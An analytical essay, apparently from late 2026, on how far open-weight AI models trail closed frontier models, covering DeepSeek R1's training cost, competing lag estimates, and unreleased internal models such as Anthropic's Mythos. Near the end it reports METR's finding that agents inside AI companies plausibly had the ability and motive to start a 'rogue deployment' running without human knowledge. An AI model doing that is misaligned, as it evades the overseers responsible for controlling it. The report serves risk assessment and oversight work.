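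Some commentators doubted the number, but it is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size on the same amount of data takes about 2.5 million chip-hours. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, that took 56 days to train on 1,024 chips. This would have cost $2.75 million at the same rent, but the team preferred to report the time because they thought a single dollar figure gave a poor picture of the resources involved. The 56 days cover only the application of a finished recipe, not the research that led to it.

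The $294,000 for R1 covers 147,000 chip-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training data and 41,000 for R1 itself. It leaves out V3-Base, the model R1 was trained from. With V3 included, the runs cost about $5.9 million, and R1 accounts for about 5 percent of the computing. The figure also excludes the trials on the smaller model and any failed attempts. The researchers discuss failed attempts in the supplement but do not give their cost. The *Nature* article was the first to give R1's training cost, and headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* made it easy to mistake the cost of a final stage for that of the whole project.

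Neither figure includes buying chips or paying staff, and the *Nature* paper has well over a hundred authors. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, though he cautions that the reports may be wrong. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4 percent of that total. Amodei concludes that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of the American laboratories.

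For a forecaster, the cost of repeating DeepSeek's whole effort matters less than the cost of building on its model. Repeating the effort would have taken a large team and perhaps a billion dollars' worth of chips. But V3-Base had been free to download since December, so anyone with the recipe and some skill could have added reasoning to it for a few hundred thousand dollars of computing. A scenario that counts only the companies able to train a frontier model from scratch leaves out everyone who could afford to add reasoning to an existing one.

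### The reaction

The V3 report had been public for a month before investors paid much attention. After R1 came out, DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store and, according to NBC DFW, roiled American markets. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. Investors feared that the leading American companies would lose their dominance and that cheaper training would reduce chip sales. Amodei found the fall baffling. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on better models because smarter systems are so valuable. He also suspected that R1 drew so much notice because it was the first model to show users its chain of thought, an interface choice unrelated to the model's quality.

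R1's influence lasted longer among researchers. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher guessed that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

### What R1 refuted

R1 came out little more than half a year into the couple of years that Aschenbrenner's forecast covered, too early to refute his prediction of divergence. But the episode did undermine his reason for expecting it.

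*Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, estimated that the leading laboratories' secrets were worth a tenfold to hundredfold increase in computing power, or more. It argued that the laboratories could protect those secrets. Many people might know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but perhaps only dozens at a given laboratory needed the key implementation details, and a company could vet and monitor them.

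Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, competitors knew nearly enough to do the same. DeepSeek's researchers already had GRPO and could find the remaining details by experiment. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* describes Kimi k1.5, a Moonshot AI model that learned to reason in much the same way at about the same time. Two Chinese companies had done it within months of o1, which is strong evidence against any scenario in which the leader keeps a method like this to itself for a year.

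Aschenbrenner thought the American lead would hold unless the laboratories leaked their secrets, and he expected them to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months if security did not improve. R1 would bear out his warning if someone had passed o1's details to DeepSeek, but no public evidence shows that this happened. Some at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would not have required a leak. Better security inside OpenAI would also not have stopped rivals from working out the method themselves.

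o1 may not have been typical. Its method turned out to be simple and cheap, but a later advance might depend on a huge cluster or on many small tricks that are hard to guess. R1 doesn't show how long a secret of that kind would last.

### The case that R1 was an ordinary event

Amodei's essay, written within days of R1's release, is the best statement of the view that R1 changed little. He notes that a given level of capability gets cheaper every year as methods and chips improve, and he guessed that the cost was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, for a few tens of millions of dollars, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by then. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, a gap he put at roughly a factor of two in training cost, so a price about eight times lower would have been normal.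 V3 was about five times cheaper if Sonnet cost $30 million and about nine times cheaper if it cost $50 million, which is roughly on the trend.

He thought R1 was less impressive than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was spending little on it, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could temporarily build good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. He expected this to end soon, as the leaders raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

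Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. But parts of his argument have held up well. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* also put V3 close to the expected cost. Eight months after the essay, DeepSeek published its own figure of $294,000 for R1, which confirmed his guess that R1 was very cheap to make once V3 existed.

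Amodei's argument still implies a short lag. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls fourfold a year, a company that spends half as much as the leader gets there six months later, and one that spends a third as much gets there about nine and a half months later. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the major American companies, and he judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. These figures agree, but they are rough, and the arithmetic assumes that the follower learns the same methods as the leader. On this view, DeepSeek could stay within a year of the frontier without a breakthrough.

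He hoped export controls would lengthen the lag, and he expected them to widen the difference in chips greatly with the next generation of clusters. By the same arithmetic, a follower would be about twenty months behind a leader with ten times as much to spend.

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* ten weeks after R1. In mid-2026 of their scenario, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. That lag is a little longer than R1's four months and far shorter than the lead of years that Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to have if they protected their secrets. The scenario accounts for a close Chinese follower but makes much less of DeepSeek's decision to give its model away.

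### What happened to the gap afterwards

Amodei's crossover point implies that R1 arrived at an unusually favourable moment and that the gap would then widen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, supports him. It compares when closed and open models first reached the same scores on 17 benchmarks, and finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. The trend was much the same on public benchmarks and on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on.

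Other comparisons disagree. On the index that Raschka uses, R1 did not have the smallest gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026, after the other analysis had appeared. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, think the gap moves in cycles. A closed laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out how it did so and catch up. By their measure, open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each cycle as in the one before. That fits what happened between o1 and R1, but it contradicts Amodei's expectation that rising costs would soon leave most followers behind.

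Cloutier and colleagues also claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but it fits R1's weaker results in code editing and how little DeepSeek had trained it on software engineering. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models of mid-2026, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, R1 took four months to match o1 on contest problems, and open models needed about another year and a half to become useful for work that companies pay for.

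## Measuring how far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the lag by matching scores. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on date D, and the model scores S on some test. Let T be the first date on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least S. Then

lag = D − T

To measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, a researcher has to choose which test to use, which closed models to include, and how close two scores must be to count as equal. Estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months, mostly because researchers made these choices differently.

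### An example from December 2026

Raschka used the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for his 3 December comparison. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index is unreliable for comparisons over several years because its tests change from version to version.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on the Progress Index, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, 64 days earlier, on 1 September. Amazon published Ergo, which scores 323, on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached the same level.

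After release, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi's lag was 93 days and Ergo's was 177. If a new open leader appeared every 60 days, always 64 days behind at release, the best open model would be 94 days behind on average. Quoting only lags at release therefore makes open models look closer to the frontier than their users find them.

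Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on 3 December, scored 368, which put it 31 points ahead of Kimi and 45 ahead of Ergo. These gaps measure how much better the leader is now, not how long an open model will take to reach its score.

Small choices change the measured lag even in this simple example. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October, and counting from that day would shorten the lag at release from 64 days to 52. The Intelligence Index also ranked the models differently. In October it gave Kimi 55 points, Claude Fable 5.1 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 58, so the lag on that index would be counted from the release of Opus 5.5 instead of Fable 5.1. By 4 December, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S.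 Model Level* (2026). The leading laboratories had released new models in the meantime, though a change in the index's tests could explain some of the difference.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI has measured the lag several times. In 2024, it compared models on individual benchmarks and estimated that open models were about a year behind. It now uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale even though no model has been run on every benchmark. The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty.

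In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open models took to match the best closed models' scores. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch rounded the average to three months in its headline. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch thought the gap in October 2025 was probably smaller than it looked, because several strong open models had too few results to be scored.

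Because the scores are noisy, Epoch counts a statistical tie as catching up. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The same rule also puts Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model of July 2024, so Epoch's measured gap was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka counts Llama 3.1 405B as 71 days behind.

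Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a more careful procedure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To judge significance, they resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these trials, they counted it as having caught up. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open model had to score higher outright.

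The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch did not publish an interval for the four-month figure.

The four-month estimate probably understates how far behind open models are. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, 8 points is much more than four months, so the estimate is low largely because it resolves uncertainty in open models' favor. Six months is closer to what most people would mean by the lag.

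The pace changes, though. The best closed score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, a little over one point a month. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a rise of about two points a month. A gap of 8 points equals about seven months at the earlier pace and less than four at the later one. The comparison is rough because Epoch refits the index as results come in. For example, o3's score rose from 144 to 147 between October 2025 and May 2026, although the model did not change. Still, open models can fall further behind in points while their lag in months stays the same or shrinks.

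### One model measured six ways

Within a few months, four groups compared Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with closed models, and the gap they measured depended heavily on the test.

The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the lag formula to the Intelligence Index. On 17 June it put GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 3.4 months behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, thought GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI found its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Cloutier and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on their set of tests for AI agents, six months after GPT-5.2 came out.

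Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of hacking test for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The second used cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. On one of them, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5.

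| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tests | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
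| AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

AISI's two results suggest that open models do worse when they have to follow a long plan. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of the plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro shows the same pattern. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the range it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then.

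AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for those released from January to September 2025. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underrated them. It also warns that these results don't predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

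Barry's October 2026 estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking is longer than AISI's figure. Part of the difference may come from how Epoch counts. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that October's best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. This measures the lag as of October, not as of the open-weight model's release. Cloutier and colleagues were already writing about that model, GLM-5.3, on 21 August, so counting from its release would shorten the lag by about two months and bring it close to AISI's figure.

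### Public and private benchmarks

The 2026 estimates of the lag differ most depending on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, May 2026) uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. Open models were four to six months behind on its nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on its eight private ones.

The study sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to cross each one and the first open model to do so. For several thresholds, these were o1-preview and, 4.3 months later, DeepSeek's R1. A strong new open model can cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models crossed long ago, and each can count as a data point. Kimi K2.5, for example, accounts for a ten-month gap on one benchmark, although Ihle says the model itself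 was closer to the frontier than that. The study measures how long each gap lasts before an open model closes it, so its figures tend to be longer than Raschka's, which use only the highest level each model reached.

This doesn't explain why private benchmarks give a longer lag than public ones, since the study treats both the same way. Ihle suspects that developers of open models train on material resembling public tests, or fail to remove test questions from their training data. The newsletter Interconnects makes a milder version of this point, saying that the leading Chinese laboratories presumably focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones because they want to look as if they are always just behind the best closed models. It adds that it would be naive to think this is the only reason they appear close. It also says that open models are very far behind on WeirdML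 and ARC-AGI-2, which test unfamiliar problems.

Some of the gap on private benchmarks may be an artefact of testing. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private benchmark, and closed developers' servers receive the questions of another, ARC-AGI, during testing. Both could raise closed models' scores and exaggerate the lag. So could a "winner's curse", because the first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a lucky run. If testers try more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to be lucky.

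The measured lag looks too short if nobody tested the closed model that first reached a threshold, and too long if nobody tested the first open model to reach it. In Ihle's study, Claude Opus 4.7 judged which thresholds had this problem, and the researchers sometimes overruled it, always to include a data point. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard public test, every score they used for the first open model to cross a threshold was self-reported.

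Open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI wrote and ran the test itself.

### Length of task

Another way to compare models is by the length of the tasks they can finish. The research organisation METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found open models about 4.4 months behind. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, 1.74 times what Mozilla's fit implies for open models at the same date.

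Mozilla also reports that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Its ratio confirms that the 5.5-month figure belongs to closed models, since a lag of 4.4 months at that rate gives 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

That extrapolation has weak support. Mozilla calls its computation a simplified reproduction, and METR has tested few open models. A commenter under Ihle's study noted that METR's latest result for a Chinese model was a 58-minute horizon for Kimi K2 in November 2025, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, more than eight months earlier.

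Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Mozilla reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in blind votes on website code and nearly tied the best closed model at command-line tasks. On professional knowledge work it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which by the usual formula means judges would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. Most of these scores come from the vendors.

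### Why two studies disagree about the trend

Ihle finds that the gap has grown since R1, while Cloutier and colleagues find that the catch-up time halves with each era. Their disagreement is mostly about R1 itself.

Ihle's study counts R1 as closing a gap of 4.3 months, so later gaps of four to six months on public tests look like growth. Cloutier and colleagues scored the first R1 12.1 points below o1-preview, the closed model that began the reasoning era, so they did not count it as having caught up. They counted the improved R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. For the next era, they found that Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. These gaps are 29 to 44 percent shorter than 8.5 months, which is less than the halving they describe. If they had accepted the first R1, their gaps would also have stayed flat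 or grown. The two studies give nearly the same figures on public tests for 2026.

They also chose different benchmarks. RedMonk (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one that all or most models have effectively solved. When two models both score near the maximum, the measured gap between them disappears even if one is better. Cloutier and colleagues avoid this by choosing new benchmarks for each era, but their three eras then have no common scale. Their latest set tests command-line work, web research, banking tasks and software engineering.

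Open models have gained most in coding. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a mid-2026 post from a company that sells services for running models, found that the lag on a coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks the lag had grown moderately, and the average of all 18 had stayed just under five months. The date in the title comes from extending a falling trend line to zero. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's index.

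The estimated lag also depends on the index used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a chart based on the Artificial Analysis index using ECI scores, and the result differed from the original, which shows the lag collapsing at the end. A commenter replied that Epoch's own analysis agrees closely with the Artificial Analysis figures. The lag on public tests has probably stayed at around four to six months since 2025, with individual releases coming much closer.

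### Which estimate to use

For a scenario about misuse, the important date is when anyone can first download a model with a dangerous ability. A forecaster should use the lag at release in the relevant field and lean towards the shorter estimates, because one capable release is enough to make the ability available. For hacking, that means four to seven months. AISI cautions against applying its result to other abilities, so it should not be used to estimate the lag for biological weapons.

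For a scenario in which companies or governments depend on open models, the relevant figure is the lag on an average day, which is about four to six months. If they use the models for unfamiliar work, such as original research, the eight-to-ten-month lag on private benchmarks is a better guide. Ihle speculates that the gap on real tasks is probably larger still.

These figures all measure gaps that open models have already closed, so they don't directly show when an open model will match today's best closed one. Barry estimates that the best open-weight model of mid-October 2026 was at the level of closed models from between mid-March and mid-April. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so open models had apparently not matched its hacking ability almost six months later. After a jump like GPT-5.5's, it is better to treat the usual lag as a minimum.

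All of these estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's public release, so a scenario that follows a laboratory's unreleased models has to add the time the laboratory held them before release.

By these measures, *AI 2027* was about right to put its one open-weight model less than eight months behind. Kokotajlo's later guess implies a gap of eleven to twenty-two months in 2028, which is longer than any of the 2026 estimates, including those from private benchmarks. For that guess to be right, the leader would have to pull further ahead of its followers than it had by December 2026.

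## Unreleased models and the true distance to the frontier

The lags in the previous section all start on the day the public could first use a closed model, but the company that built the model had it earlier. The internal frontier is therefore ahead of the public one. The time between a company first having a level of capability and first selling it is the holding time. So:

lag to the internal frontier = lag to the public frontier + holding time

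Suppose a developer's staff use a closed model for three months before its release, and an open-weight model matches it five months after release. The open model then arrives eight months after the staff began using a model of that level. Outsiders can use benchmarks to estimate the five-month gap, but developers seldom publish how long their staff used a model before release.

How long a laboratory holds a model before releasing it matters little to someone choosing a model today, but it matters a lot in a scenario about which laboratory builds AGI first, because laboratories can use unreleased models in their research.

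### Two hidden generations in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a gap between internal and released models. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2 and decides not to release it, citing the danger but mainly wanting to use the model for its own research. A footnote adds that further training is still improving Agent-2 quickly, and that a few months often pass between an internal result and a release anyway, partly because staff need time to attack the model and find its faults. OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March, and in May it still has no near-term plans to sell either model.

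| 2027 | OpenBrain's best internal model | Best model it sells |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | Agent-1 |
| March | Agent-3 | Agent-1 |
| July | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini |
| September | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini |

Suppose a follower releases a model in June that is exactly as good as Agent-1. Epoch AI's method puts the follower's lag at zero, because no better model has been released. But OpenBrain has had a better model since January and an even better one since March, so the follower is at least five months behind. OpenBrain is also using both unreleased models for its research.

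When the trailing American companies approach OpenBrain's January level in July, they would probably lead a public ranking briefly, because OpenBrain is still selling Agent-1. Those companies drop far behind when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, even though no one's research has changed that week. Agent-3-mini is itself a smaller model distilled from Agent-3, so a company that caught up with it would still trail Agent-3.

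Few people in the story know enough to correct the ranking. About 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 American officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counted only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-2.

Kokotajlo and colleagues reason the same way about DeepSeek's R1, which came out about a month after the full release of o1 in December 2024. They think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something comparable to R1 a few months before the launch.

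### Holding times that can be dated

Companies rarely say when they first had a model, so the record is thin.

| Model | Earliest dated sign of it | General release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ended around August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained between late January and late April 2024 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
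| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February 2026 | None; its successor Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 | 105 days |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, and the o3 dates come from Epoch AI. The Sonnet dates follow from Amodei's remark in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier.

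These intervals don't show whether holding times are growing, because each starts from a different event. The seven months for GPT-4 start at the end of pretraining (the long first stage of training, mostly on text), when the network isn't yet much use to anyone, so they overstate how long OpenAI had a working model. The o3 interval is too short, since OpenAI must have had the model before announcing it. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, comparing it only with the models on sale left out o3, which OpenAI had already shown and which Epoch AI later scored at 147, against 143 for o1.

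Companies also report results from systems that outsiders can't use. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's list of models includes Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, dated 8 May 2026, marked as unreleased and listed without a score. Such results show that a capability exists, but they are a poor guide to the general gap. A system that does well in one contest may be too expensive or too narrow for even its developer to use much.

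### The Mythos case

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-documented case. Anthropic expected Claude Mythos Preview to be so capable that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. In April Anthropic gave it to a few partners for defensive security work but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic said its safety policy had not required this decision. Another company with an equally capable model might therefore have sold it at once, and nobody could have predicted from Anthropic's rules how long it would hold the model back.

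Other measurements confirm that the hidden lead was large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April. *Over eight months of progress in two* measured general ability with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and found about half a year's normal progress in two months. That version may include internal benchmarks that nobody outside Anthropic can check, and Benjamin Todd noted that Epoch AI had published no official score for the model.

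Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, but for about three of those five months, Anthropic's staff had a model stronger than anything on Epoch's chart. Epoch AI acknowledges that it includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. It says this may make its estimate too low but doesn't estimate by how much.

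On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that detect certain kinds of request, and when they detect hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 is far better at writing exploits. In June the public therefore got general ability close to the internal frontier, but not the same hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had no clear timeline for offering Mythos 5 more widely, and OpenAI also limited unrestricted hacking models to vetted users.

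Other classifiers target work on frontier AI itself, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips, because Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers that may lack comparable safeguards. So the model that Anthropic's customers use can be close to the internal one at most tasks but perform like a model a generation older at frontier AI work, which matters most for takeoff. A single holding time for the whole model doesn't reflect this difference.

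The case also gives a rough bound on a real open-weight lag. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's score on Raschka's index 175 days after 9 June. Anthropic may have reached that level at any time between 24 February, when it had an early version of a weaker model, and 9 June. If no other laboratory got there sooner, and Anthropic had nothing better than that early version in February, Ergo was 175 to 280 days behind the internal frontier, or roughly six to nine months. The range is wide because Anthropic has not said when Fable 5 was ready.

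Even the date of public release can be uncertain. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, reports that in late June the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price. One commenter recalled that Fable 5 had been available for only a day or so, though another had used it for about five days. If Anthropic withdrew it from sale for some weeks, the public frontier moved backwards, and none of the usual lag formulas allow for that.

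### Will companies hold models for longer?

*Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will trail internal ones by three to six months. It suggests that earlier delays did little harm because each model was only slightly better than the one before. It expects delays to grow as models need more vetting and the slow-moving government takes a larger part in release decisions. An American executive order, EO 14409, is some sign of this. It sets up a classified process for assessing models' hacking ability and has the government work with companies to select "trusted partners" for early access, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). These partners' access would fall between the internal and public frontiers and would probably not appear on any index.

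The essay gives perhaps a 10 percent chance that the Mythos generation is the last that nearly anyone can buy, and a better-than-even chance that companies won't widely sell AI that beats human AI researchers until they have superintelligence. A commenter objected that companies could hardly keep growing without selling better models. Others suggested in reply that companies could sell cheaper, distilled versions (as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*), give investors private demonstrations, or take government money.

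Companies have a strong commercial reason to release ordinary models quickly, because training costs money and a competitor with a similar model will take their customers if they wait. That reason weakens once a model speeds up its owner's research, since using the chips internally may then be worth more than renting them out. Each month of delay also matters more at that point, because it hides more progress. I expect the delay before release to stay at a few months until one laboratory is clearly ahead, but I wouldn't trust that estimate afterwards.

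### Errors in the other direction

Adding the leader's holding time can also exaggerate the gap. Followers hold models back too. If a forecaster wants to know how far apart two laboratories are, the follower's holding time has to come off:

distance between laboratories = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

DeepSeek had a model from the R1 series by December 2024, weeks before it published R1. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before releasing the weights. These delays were short, but a company can also keep its best model closed indefinitely. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, according to Epoch AI's list.

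Withholding these two models hid little progress, because they scored about the same as open-weight models on Epoch's index. Qwen3-Max scored 144.9, slightly less than an open-weight Qwen model from two months earlier. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 in the spring of 2026, when the best open-weight model so far, Kimi K2.5, had 148.2. Both differences are well within the index's margin of error.

The correction for unreleased models applies only to some scenarios. In a race, a follower's model matters as soon as it works, even if it stays on the follower's own servers. But a terrorist who needs downloadable weights has to wait for their release, however long the developer has had them.

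Models also improve while a company holds them. In its hacking scores, Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger April version that Anthropic gave its partners. Counting from 24 February therefore treats a capability Anthropic reached in April as if it had existed in February. The date of first use gives the longest possible holding time for the finished model, so a forecaster who always adds that time to the public lag will overestimate the leader's advantage.

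### Proposals to disclose the gap or limit it

Most of the proposals concern safety inside the companies, but several would also help forecasters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company, instead of afterwards. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a step in that direction. If a company published the date of each assessment, outsiders would learn roughly when its holding time began.

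Rules that apply only at public release don't cover this period. A law that applies when a company "deploys" a system or places it on the market may not cover a system that only the company's staff use. OpenBrain uses this loophole against the British government. Company reports can also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6, although staff were using Mythos Preview by the end of that month.

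METR has gone furthest in getting outsiders access to unreleased models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used AI internally and how quickly it was improving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main finding: agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human knowing. That is a good reason to care about internal models whatever the lag turns out to be. But the companies could redact their information before publication, so the exercise did not give the public a figure for the lag. METR ran a second exercise from August to October, and in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss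 of control* it asks developers for evidence of how much AI is accelerating capability growth internally.

The AI Futures Project wants to limit the gap between unreleased and public models as well as disclose it. AI 2040 lists this among the policies governments should adopt soon, before any deal with China. The critic who welcomed the proposal argued that equal access for insiders and outsiders would let more people understand AI and share in its benefits. However, the later stages of the plan require publicly released AIs to be bad at AI research, which would deliberately keep a gap in that one skill, much as Anthropic's classifiers do.

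*Model access for third-parties* makes a narrower proposal that leaves aside the public and rival laboratories and would give outside safety researchers and auditors the best internal models. It suggests this could be worth more than a tenfold increase in outside organisations' staff, because a researcher with a much better model gets much more done. Supporters in the comments said that Fable 5's safeguards had already blocked some of their work. One METR employee said that always being subject to them would be pretty bad for measuring AI research ability. OpenAI had let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions, while a commenter from the evaluation group Apollo Research said Apollo had no equivalent access to Fable 5. Another commenter warned that anyone known to have special access becomes a target for spies.

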